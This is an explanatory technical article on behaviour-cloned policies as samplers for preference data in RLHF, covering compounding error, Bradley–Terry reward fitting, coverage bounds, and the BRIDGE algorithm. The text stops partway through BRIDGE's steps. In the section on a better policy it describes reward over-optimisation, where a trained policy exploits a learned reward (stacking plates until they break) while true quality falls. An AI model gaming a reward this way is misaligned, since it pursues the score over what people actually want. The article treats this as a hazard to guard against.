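# Behaviour cloning as the source of trajectories for preference datasets

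## What a cloned policy is and how its trajectories become preference data

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements, each recording which of two behaviours someone considered better. Developers use these datasets to train robots, game-playing agents and language models on tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot easily write a formula for it. The behaviours often come from a system that has learned to imitate experts through behaviour cloning. The choice of system affects how many judgements developers need and how much they can learn from them about what people want.

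A robot that clears a dinner table receives an observation at each moment, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as closing its gripper. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One run of the policy, successful or not, produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions. A short piece of a trajectory is a clip. If a skilled person steers the arm by remote control, the trajectory is a demonstration. A preference label records which of two trajectories an annotator judged better. The labels reflect a true reward, which measures how good each step is, but the robot's developers do not know this reward.

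### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Suppose the expert has cleared the table *n* times, in *H* steps each time. Behaviour cloning (BC) treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a search through a set of policies Π for the one that makes the expert's actions most probable:

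$$\pi^{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_h(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

Here *s* and *a* are the situation and the expert's action at step *h* of demonstration *i*. Negating the sum gives a loss to minimise. If the expert reached for a plate and the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. The network trained to minimise this loss is called the cloned policy, or clone. Language-model developers train in the same way, using written answers as demonstrations and treating the next piece of text as the action. They call the result a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

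Every term in that sum comes from a situation the expert met, but once the clone is running, its own actions determine what it meets next. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and the plate tips, the clone is more likely to make another mistake, because the expert never tipped a plate and so no demonstration shows how to recover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this problem, called compounding error, leads to a bound on the clone's losses that grows with the square of the task's length.

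*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why a clone's losses can grow with the square of the task length. If the clone errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers from an error, its first error falls on step *t* of an *H*-step task with probability ε(1−ε)^(*t*−1), and it loses the remaining *H*−*t*+1 steps. At an error rate of 1%, the clone loses about 2 steps on average in a 20-step task and about 7.2 in a 40-step task, so doubling the length multiplies the loss by more than three and a half. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that over *T* steps a clone's performance can fall short of the expert's by at most *T*²ε, and noted that on some problems the shortfall does grow quadratically.

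In their remedy, DAgger, the learner runs, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the developers retrain on everything collected so far. The extra cost then grows as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to it if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a tipped plate, *u* is small. If one slip can ruin the rest of the task, *u* is about as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert who is always available, which Macuglia and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. They use preference labels instead, since a person can judge what the learner did without having to demonstrate the correction.

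How badly errors compound depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. With discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, the error grows at most polynomially with the task's length, and the log-loss above can sometimes remove this growth. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions, such as joint movements, a smooth, deterministic clone can suffer an error exponential in the task's length, even when the expert is simple and the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or draw their actions from a diffusion model can avoid this exponential error. So can plain cloning, if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements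 in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same distinction between discrete and continuous control, and studies action chunking and exploratory data collection as ways around the problem. A clone of the table-clearing expert may therefore stray far from its demonstrations where a clone of a writer would not.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, set out the full procedure for video games. Language-model training has the same skeleton, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it. For the robot it would go like this:

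1. Experts demonstrate the task.
2. The developers train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
3. The clone clears tables, perhaps several hundred times, and the developers store its trajectories. Some runs are clean. In others a fork lands on the floor.
4. A program draws pairs of trajectories or clips from the store, either at random or by picking the pairs on which several draft reward models disagree most.
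5. An annotator marks the better of each pair. The annotator may also call a tie, or declare the two incomparable, in which case the pair drops out.
6. The developers fit a reward model to the labels, a function that scores trajectories and stands in for the unknown true reward.
7. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adjusts a policy until it scores highly under the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves.

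Developers can stop there or repeat the later steps. Ibarz and colleagues repeat them, sending clips from the newly trained policy back to the annotator, so the clone supplies only the first batch of comparisons. In a single pass, the clone supplies the whole dataset, and any behaviour it doesn't show is missing from the data.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write *R*(τ) for the reward model's output summed over the steps of trajectory τ. The probability that an annotator prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is then

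$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The developers choose the reward model that makes the recorded labels most probable. With τ⁺ for the preferred trajectory in a pair and τ⁻ for the rejected one, that means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)} \log \sigma\big(R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-)\big)$$

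In one pair of clips from the robot, clip A shows it carrying three plates to the sink. The current reward model scores the three trips 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 2.4. In clip B the robot carries two plates and then knocks over a glass, for scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.8, a total of 0.9. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. If the annotator prefers A, the pair adds −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20 to the loss, and training slightly widens the gap between the clips' scores. If the annotator prefers B, perhaps because the robot also broke a plate in A and the reward model didn't penalise it, the pair adds 1.70, and training narrows the gap with a correction about four and a half times as strong.

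The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' totals, so whatever the clips have in common cancels. If the clone leaves crumbs on the cloth in every run, no comparison between its runs can show how much people mind crumbs. Coverage is how well the sampled trajectories represent the behaviour on which developers will later use the reward model, and theorists measure it with coverage coefficients.

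Real annotators vary in reliability. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common extension that multiplies the difference in reward by a rationality coefficient, which is higher for more reliable annotators. They also note that a somewhat noisy annotator can be more informative than a perfect one. If an annotator picks A over B 82% of the time, that rate shows roughly how much better A is, whereas the choices of an annotator who always picks A show only that A is better.

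### Simulated annotators

Many experiments in this field use no human judges. Researchers choose a task with a known reward, hide that reward from the learner, and have a program label each pair of trajectories by comparing their total rewards. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) does this with a handcrafted reward for drone manoeuvres. A simulated annotator costs almost nothing, so researchers can run the same experiment many times, and they can use the hidden reward to measure exactly how well the trained policy does.

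Ideal simulated teachers are unlike people, so *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, introduced simulated teachers with a range of irrationalities. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) describes several of these teachers. An "oracle" always prefers the clip with the larger total reward, a "skip" teacher discards 10% of the pairs, a "myopic" one gives more weight to the end of the clip, and a "mistake" one mislabels 10% of the pairs. Human errors are less regular. Kaufmann and colleagues list fatigue, the order of the questions and the influence of earlier examples, and cite a finding that people judging language models favour assertive answers over factual ones. A result obtained with an oracle is therefore good evidence about which trajectories are worth comparing, but weaker evidence about how many labels real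 people would have to give.

### Reasons for sampling from the clone

The argument for using a clone as the sampling policy (the policy whose trajectories annotators see) depends on five claims, each of which could be false or true only for some tasks.

One reason to start with a cloned policy is that random behaviour rarely reaches anything worth judging. An annotator has no sensible way to choose between two clips of an untrained robot waving its arm over a table. Kaufmann and colleagues note that trajectories from early in training can be very bad or irrelevant, which makes for unnatural questions. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* also describes a circular problem, in which nothing guides the policy until a reward model exists, but the reward model needs labelled trajectories. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation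 and Self-Supervised Learning*, judged it infeasible to train randomly behaving agents from human feedback alone without an enormous volume of fast interactions. The team first cloned human players in a simulated house, expecting that people would be more willing to keep interacting with an agent that showed rudimentary competence. This reason should be strongest for tasks that need a long run of correct actions, and weakest where random actions sometimes succeed.

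Demonstrations show good behaviour but contain few mistakes, so comparing them with one another gives little contrast, and many different rewards can explain the same expert behaviour. A clone adds contrast because its errors compound, so it reliably makes mistakes. Contrast can also come from other sources. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019), a user steered an agent by picking one short behaviour from several, and the rejected options served as the worse halves of the pairs. The developers had tried cloning first and found that the clones often did much worse than the demonstrations. Combining cloning with preference learning gave worse results than preference learning alone.

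A practical advantage of cloning is that the policy does not change while annotators work, so developers can generate thousands of trajectories in advance and send them to many people at once. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) runs the clone inside a learned simulation of the environment, so generating trajectories needs no real robot, and a program ranks them automatically. When people judge the trajectories, the bottleneck is how much information they can provide. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that preferences convey only a few hundred bits per person per hour, and adding more unlabelled clips does not raise that rate.

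Macuglia and colleagues stress safety as the reason to start from a clone in robotics, industry and health care. A policy that explores from scratch can damage hardware or users' trust long before it learns anything, whereas a clone starts close to the expert's behaviour. This argument is weaker in continuous control. Simchowitz and colleagues built a stable simulated system, deliberately designed as a worst case, and compared several learned policies with random inputs and with no input at all. Random and zero inputs produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. Resembling the expert on the expert's own data therefore does not guarantee safe behaviour over a long run.

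The last claim is that the clone's trajectories are relevant to later training. That training usually starts from the clone, so comparisons between its trajectories concern choices the policy actually has to make. Lambert reports that language-model developers want preference data to be "on-policy", meaning loosely that it comes from the current family of models, and that they may collect it on the SFT model before the next stage of training. Models differ in how they phrase things, so labels on output from a closely related model should carry over better. Lambert adds that the need for such data is not well documented, though many published training reports are consistent with it.

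### The worry about a better policy

That argument from relevance weakens as training succeeds. Suppose the demonstrators carried plates one at a time. The clone does too, so every label compares two ways of carrying a single plate. During reinforcement learning, the policy then tries stacking plates. No annotator has judged a stack, so the reward model has to extrapolate from single plates to score it. If the score is too low, training steers the policy away from a better method. If it is too high, the policy stacks the plates higher and higher, even as they break. Lambert describes this second pattern, over-optimisation, as a basic hazard of training on a learned reward, in which the score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then declines.

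Labels on a clone's behaviour may therefore provide little information about the better policy that developers hope to get from them. They are less informative the further the final policy moves from the clone, and more informative if the clone's varied behaviour includes some early signs of the better behaviour. The obvious fix is to collect new comparisons from the policy as it improves, but this means paying annotators again and waiting for them, which gives up part of the convenience of a fixed sampler.

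### Three roles of the clone

A single cloned policy often does three jobs in the same project, and people easily run them together. It can be the sampler of queries, whose trajectories the annotator compares. It can be the starting point, whose network weights reinforcement learning goes on to adjust. And it can be the reference policy, to which a penalty keeps the trained policy close. In language models the penalty usually takes the form

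$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[R(\tau)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Lambert notes that the reference is most often the SFT model but can be a later checkpoint. The penalty is also a partial answer to the plate-stacking problem, because it discourages the policy from going where the reward model has no data. A high β holds back real improvements along with spurious ones.

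A clone can do some of these jobs and not others. Developers could label a clone's trajectories and then train a fresh policy from random weights. A team with no budget for annotators may start from its own SFT model but take its comparisons from a public dataset of other models' answers. The algorithm of Macuglia and colleagues searches only among policies near the clone, but it collects preferences on trajectories from the two policies in that region that look most informative, and neither has to be the clone.

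When a run that starts with cloning beats one that starts from scratch, the gain may come from more informative comparisons, a better initial policy, or both. To measure how much the clone helps as a source of trajectories, an experimenter has to keep the initial policy and the reference fixed and change only which policy generates the trajectories shown to annotators.

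## How the sampling policy limits what comparisons reveal about the reward

Anything two runs share cancels when an annotator compares them, so the sampling policy determines which parts of the reward the labels can reveal. Many features differ only slightly between runs, and it takes many labels to learn their value. Statistical theory offers ways to calculate how many labels a given sampling policy needs.

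### What counts as a good estimate

Comparisons never determine a reward completely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown even if annotators compared every possible pair infinitely often and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model. For whole trajectories, the main remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, which moves reward from one moment to another. Suppose the true reward gives the robot one point for each plate it puts in the sink, and another reward gives half a point for picking the plate up and half for putting it in the sink. Every run in which all the plates reach the sink has the same total under both rewards, so comparing such runs cannot distinguish them. Comparing clips can distinguish them, because a clip may end while the robot is still holding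 a plate. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so this ambiguity is harmless.

Annotators who never err reveal less about the reward than those who sometimes do, because their labels give only the order of outcomes. Skalse and colleagues show that this order is not enough in tasks that involve chance. For example, a simulated oracle's labels can establish that a clean run beats a chipped plate and that a chipped plate beats a broken one, but not whether a fast method that breaks a plate one time in ten beats a slow method that never does.

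These results assume that annotators see every possible pair, but in practice they see only trajectories the sampler produced. Their comparisons therefore also can't reveal the value of anything that stays constant across those trajectories. This can do harm because the best policy may depend on that value.

Researchers judge an estimated reward by its pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs it puts in the right order), by its correlation with true returns (a return is the total reward of a trajectory), or by the true return of a policy trained on it. Developers care most about the trained policy, but measuring it takes a full training run. The measures can disagree badly. Here are four ways of clearing a table, with the scores of two imaginary reward models:

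| Method | True return | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plates, slowly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Single plates, quickly | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Short stacks | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tall stacks | −5 | 4 | 3 |

Each model orders three of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 50%. A policy that maximises model A's score builds tall stacks and earns −5, while one that maximises model B's score builds short stacks and earns 3, the best result available. Both models' scores correlate negatively with true returns (−0.61 for A and −0.11 for B), so the correlations do not indicate that B leads to the best policy. If developers test the models only on runs from a clone that carries single plates, A's accuracy is 100% and B's is 0%.

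A reward model's accuracy therefore means little unless we know which pairs it was measured on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution of pairs, and warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs may mislead if they differ substantially from what the policy produces during training. In experiments with a synthetic true reward, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The intended use also matters. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted how well a model picked the best of several finished answers, but for reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same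 model family.

Part of the explanation is that training starts from a particular policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient, the usual reinforcement learning method for language models. In their setting, each output has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability, and a higher logit gives a higher probability. In the simplest version, an output's logit changes at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its score from the reward model exceeds the policy's average score. So if the clone builds a tall stack once in a million runs, model A's mistake has almost no effect at first. Longer training weakens this protection, because the starting probability needed to keep the mistake harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. Some errors even help, because a score that is too low for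 a mediocre output can keep the policy from settling on it.

Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that weight each mistake by how much harm it would do from a given starting policy. Across three families of language models, these measures usually tracked performance after training better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

### How much one comparison reveals

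The effect of the sampler is easiest to calculate when the reward is linear in features. Let φ(τ) be a list of measurements of a trajectory, such as progress and damage, and let θ hold the weight that people give to each, so that the reward is θ·φ(τ). A pair of trajectories has a feature difference Δφ and a reward difference Δr = θ·Δφ. Let ℓ be the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair, with *y* = 1 if the annotator prefers the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. Differentiating ℓ once gives the direction in which the label pushes the weights, and differentiating again gives the information in the comparison:

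$$\nabla\ell = \big(\sigma(\Delta r)-y\big)\,\Delta\phi, \qquad \nabla^2\ell = \sigma'(\Delta r)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$$

The second derivative measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. A steep rise means the data rule out most other weights. The second derivative does not contain the label *y*, so the information depends only on which pair the annotator saw. The factor σ′(Δr) equals σ(Δr)(1−σ(Δr)) and peaks at 1/4, when the annotator is equally likely to choose either trajectory. The factor ΔφΔφᵀ is zero for any feature that has the same value in both trajectories.

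Information adds up over comparisons. If differences in the features are uncorrelated and average zero, and feature *j* differs within pairs with standard deviation *s*ⱼ, then *n* comparisons leave its weight with a standard error of at least

$$\mathrm{SE}_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma'\,s_j^2}}$$

Suppose annotators compare 400 pairs of the clone's runs and σ′ is always at its maximum of 1/4. The difference in progress between paired runs has a standard deviation of 1, but the difference in damage has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because the clone handles plates much as the expert did. The standard error is 1/√(400 × ¼ × 1²) = 0.1 for the progress weight and 1/√(400 × ¼ × 0.1²) = 1 for the damage weight. If the true damage weight is −1, a standard error of 1 leaves it unclear whether people mind damage at all. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take 40,000 comparisons, because the error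 shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

A policy that acts at random has the opposite weakness. It rarely gets a plate to the sink, so its runs might differ in progress by only 0.05. The same 400 comparisons then leave an error of 2 on the progress weight. But its random movements break things, and if damage differs between runs with a standard deviation of 1, the error on the damage weight falls to 0.1. Taking 200 pairs from each sampler gives an error of about 0.14 on both weights, which neither sampler could achieve alone. This assumes that annotators can judge the random runs sensibly, which is doubtful for many tasks.

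The real errors are larger than these. If the true progress weight is 1 and the differences are normally distributed, σ′ averages about 0.21 instead of 0.25, and the clone's error on damage rises to about 1.1. Correlation between features increases the errors more. When the clone loses its grip, it probably both wastes time and breaks something. If the differences in these two features have a correlation of magnitude 0.9, it is hard to tell from the labels which one people dislike, and both standard errors grow by a factor of 2.3.

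Choosing pairs carefully recovers some of the lost information. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a purely exploratory learner would query pairs whose feature differences earlier pairs covered poorly, which in the example are pairs that differ in damage. If the differences in damage follow a bell curve and annotators see only the 5% of pairs that differ most, each label carries about 5.6 times as much information on average, so about 7,200 selected comparisons provide as much information as 40,000 unselected ones. But developers can only select from behaviour already in the store. If the clone never drops a glass, they have to change the sampler, for instance by adding noise to the clone's actions to widen Δφ.

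### Pairs with an obvious winner

A flawless run next to a disaster is the easiest pair to label and often among the least informative. As the gap in reward grows, the annotator's choice becomes predictable and σ′ falls towards zero:

| Reward gap | Chance that the better run wins | σ′ | Labels needed to match one evenly balanced pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
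| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 101 |

The last column holds Δφ fixed for the feature of interest. If one run in a pair is ahead by 6 points, mostly because it finished the job and the other did not, about 100 labels on pairs like this provide as much information about a small difference in damage as one label on two evenly matched runs.

A larger reward gap can make a comparison more informative, because widening the difference in a feature also increases ΔφΔφᵀ. When only one feature differs, the information about its weight is proportional to Δr² σ′(Δr), which peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the annotator picks the better run about 92% of the time. Beyond that gap, more contrast reduces the information, so the contrast from a clone's mistakes helps only up to a point. Pairing the clone's runs with each other tends to keep σ′ high but may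 give a small Δφ, whereas pairing expert demonstrations with random behaviour gives a large Δφ and a σ′ close to zero.

### Pessimism about poorly covered behaviour

Zhu and colleagues turned this calculation into a guarantee. They assumed a linear reward with known features and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. With probability at least 1−δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂, which are those that make the labels most probable, satisfy

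$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top$$

Here θ* is the true weights, *d* is the number of features, *B* limits the size of the weights, γ is the smallest value that σ′ can take, and *C* is a constant. λ is a small number that keeps the formula usable when the data miss a direction entirely. The norm ‖v‖_Σ is √(vᵀΣv), so the left-hand side measures the error in units that depend on the sampler. For the table-clearing clone, Σ_D has an entry of 1 for progress and 0.01 for damage. If the right-hand side is 0.1 and λ is negligible, the bound allows an error of up to 0.1 on progress or up to 1 on damage.

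The bound holds for any set of pairs, including pairs from a near-deterministic clone. Such a clone makes some entries of Σ_D almost zero, so the weights in those directions could be nearly anything.

More labels do not necessarily fix this, as Zhu and colleagues showed with four options and two relevant features. In the robot example, stacking plates has a true weight of −1 and wiping the table 0.1, so stacking and wiping is worth −0.9, stacking alone −1, carrying single plates 0, and carrying single plates and wiping 0.1. Annotators compare stacking with and without wiping *n*−1 times. They compare stacking with carrying single plates only once, both without wiping, and prefer stacking with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If they do, the fitted weight on stacking is positive, and a greedy policy, which takes the option with the highest estimated reward, stacks plates and loses at least one point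 of reward. Zhu and colleagues proved that the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 however large *n* becomes, because the extra labels concern only wiping.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic algorithm that collects all the weights that fit the labels reasonably well, scores each policy by the worst of them, and picks the policy with the best worst-case score. In effect, this subtracts a penalty from the estimated value, and the penalty is larger for features that vary little in Σ_D. One label on stacking leaves a wide range of possible weights, so stacking has a low worst-case score. The weight on wiping is well known, so the algorithm learns to carry single plates and wipe, and the bound on its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. No annotator saw that combination, but because the reward is linear, the labels on wiping carry over to it. The data therefore cover the features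 of the best option without containing the option itself.

The guarantee for the pessimistic policy needs coverage only of the best policy's features, and the paper proves that no method can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor. The guarantee does not transfer neatly to neural networks. When the reward is a curved function of its parameters, the bound includes an error that does not shrink with more labels, and the paper leaves open how to remove it. The algorithm also may not be directly implementable for a network. Language-model developers already use a rough substitute, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

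### Concentrability

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption of linearity. They also allow a reward that depends on the whole trajectory instead of adding up step by step. Their measure of coverage is a concentrability coefficient, which compares a reward model's error on the behaviour that developers want with its error on the behaviour that annotators saw:

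$$e_r(\tau,\tau')=\big(r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau')\big)-\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big), \qquad C_r=\max\Big(\sup_{r\in\mathcal G_r}\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}},\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mu_0,\,\mu_1}[e_r^2]}},\;0\Big)$$

- The quantity *e*_r is the error of a candidate reward *r* on one pair, meaning the true difference in reward minus the candidate's difference.
- The numerator averages this error over pairs that consist of a trajectory from the target policy π_tar, which the developers hope to match, and one from a reference distribution μ_ref.
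- The denominator is the typical size of the same error on the labelled pairs, whose two halves come from μ₀ and μ₁. If the clone supplies every trajectory, both are the clone's distribution.
- The supremum picks the worst candidate in the set 𝒢_r that the developers are willing to consider. The outer maximum sets the coefficient to zero if no candidate underrates the target.

A large coefficient means that some candidate reward agrees with the true reward on nearly everything the annotators saw but still assigns the target far too low a value. The learned policy falls short of the target by at most √(*c* C_r² κ² log(*M*/δ)/*n*), where *c* is a constant, *M* measures the size of the set of candidates, and κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve linking rewards to choices. For Bradley–Terry labels and returns between 0 and 5, κ is about 150. The theorem assumes that the true reward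 is among the candidates and that rewards are bounded by a known limit. The algorithm is pessimistic, like the linear one, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that its planning step is computationally hard in general.

In the table-clearing example, the rewards are linear, so the coefficient is at most the size of the average feature difference between target and reference, measured in units of the clone's variation. With the clone as the reference, a target that makes one more unit of progress at the same level of damage has a coefficient of at most 1. If the target also causes one unit less damage, the limit rises to √(1² + 1²/0.01) ≈ 10. The required number of labels grows with the square of the coefficient, so guaranteeing the reduction in damage takes about 100 times as many labels. When the target is the clone itself, the coefficient is zero, so the algorithm should do at least as well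 as the clone even if it learns nothing else.

Coverage is much harder to achieve when the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory. The coefficient can then be as large as the square root of the biggest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target and under the sampler. If a task involves 20 separate choices and the clone makes each correctly 80% of the time, a target that is always right has a ratio of only 1.25 at each choice, but 1.25²⁰ ≈ 87 over the whole trajectory. With 40 choices, the ratio is about 7,500. Zhan and colleagues proved that in some tasks with good coverage at each step, no algorithm can avoid a constant loss, however many trajectory labels it has.

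A near-deterministic clone makes the denominator in this framework very small for behaviour it rarely produces. If the clone almost never stacks plates, a candidate reward that is wrong about stacking but correct about single plates has almost zero error on the labelled pairs. If both the clone and the world are deterministic, two runs from the same starting point are identical and the label is random. BRIDGE, the algorithm of Macuglia and colleagues, instead chooses which policies to compare as it learns.

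### Global and partial coverage

For language models, the amount of coverage needed also depends on the training method. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, considered the case in which the SFT model both generates the answers for labelling and serves as the reference policy π_ref. Global coverage means that no policy gives any answer a probability more than *C* times as high as π_ref does, so in practice π_ref must give every possible answer a probability of at least 1/*C*. Partial coverage applies the limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

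Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage, while reinforcement learning with a separate reward model and a KL penalty needs only partial coverage. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference policy π_ref produces only the first two. DPO has no separate reward model, so its policy π implies the reward, which is β log(π/π_ref) up to a constant. If β is 0.1 and this implied reward is 0.01 too low for both of the first two answers, each has about 90% of its proper probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which no annotator has judged. The labels cannot reveal this error because it is the same for both answers and cancels in every comparison. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy when computing the KL penalty, so it would sample the third answer and give it an enormous penalty.

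A modest experiment supports this explanation. Song and colleagues added unlabelled samples from the current policy to DPO, solely to compute a KL penalty, and left the preference data unchanged. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence from the SFT model fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44% to 50.5%.

A near-deterministic clone does not give every answer a reasonable probability, so it cannot provide global coverage. It can formally provide partial coverage, but this can be very weak. If the learned rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the theory limits the KL divergence to 20. Within that limit, a policy could become certain of an answer to which the clone gave a probability of one in 485 million. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the clone's stays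 reasonably small, and they point out that a limited KL divergence does not ensure this.

Unlucky labels can also harm a policy that stays close to the initial one. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, studied datasets that may come from a different model than the one being trained. In their three-option examples, the best option is well represented, but a single chance label favours a poor one. DPO and several of its variants then lose more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. In another example, the initial policy is already the best available, and one unlucky label against its most probable option makes it worse.

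This second result gives a reason to sample from the clone when training also starts from it. Actions that the clone favours will then appear in many pairs, so one bad label is unlikely to outweigh the rest. The clone's rare actions remain vulnerable to bad labels, since they may appear in only one or two pairs.

### How far the final policy moves from the sampler

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separated a reward model's fit to its training data from the distance that the policy later travels. Let *L* be the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data that annotators saw. The average error on the final policy's outputs is then at most

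$$\mathcal C(\theta)\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad \mathcal C(\theta)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\mathrm{train}})}$$

where θ now stands for the final policy's parameters, *D*_θ for the distribution of its prompts and outputs, and *D*_train for the distribution behind the labels. The χ² divergence measures how much more often the final policy does things that were rare in the training data. Collecting more labels of the same kind can reduce *L*, but it leaves 𝒞 unchanged.

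Suppose the clone stacks plates in 1% of its runs and the final policy does so in 50% of its own. Counting only this choice, 𝒞 is about 5, so a typical error of 0.02 on the clone's runs could become 0.1. If the clone stacks in only 0.01% of its runs, 𝒞 is about 50 and the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing because rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes that the final policy never does anything that has zero probability in the training data, and that the χ² divergence is finite. A language model gives every word some probability, so it usually meets these conditions, but 𝒞 becomes too large to be useful. The conditions are harder to meet with continuous actions. Suppose a clone positions its gripper with normally distributed noise of 1 millimetre. If the final policy's noise is more than about 1.4 times the clone's, the divergence is infinite and the theorem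 no longer applies. Even if the final policy has the same noise, aiming 3 millimetres further left makes 𝒞 about 90 for that single action.

Tang and colleagues also split 𝒞 into one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy, since these call for different remedies. Labelling answers to more representative prompts does not help if the clone never stacks plates. A mixture of samplers can help: if a tenth of the runs come from a second policy that stacks half the time, the multiplier of 50 falls to about 2.3. The reward model must then fit a wider range of behaviour with the same number of labels, so *L* may rise. Their analysis does not cover how to divide a labelling budget between lowering 𝒞 and lowering *L*. *L* is also hard to check, because it measures distance from the true reward, which preference labels do not directly measure.

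## Theoretical bounds on the comparisons needed after cloning

The bounds so far assume a fixed sampling policy, but developers can change the policy as labels arrive. They can also choose which policies to compare, so that each label rules out more candidate reward functions. Theorists' estimates of how many labels such strategies need depend heavily on how good the clone is.

### BRIDGE: searching near the clone

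Macuglia and colleagues presented their algorithm BRIDGE at the ICLR conference in 2026. It uses demonstrations to rule out most policies before anyone labels a pair. For the table-clearing robot, it would work like this:

1. The developers train a clone on *n* demonstrations. From the same recordings, they estimate how the world responds to each action, such as how often a plate slips when the gripper holds it by the rim.
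2. They draw a ball around the clone, which contains every policy whose runs are similar enough to the clone's. More demonstrations give a smaller ball.
3. The algorithm picks two policies from the ball. It prefers pairs whose average features differ in ways that earlier pairs covered poorly, and policies that visit situations where the model of the world is still uncertain.
4. The robot runs each policy once, and an annotator marks the better run.
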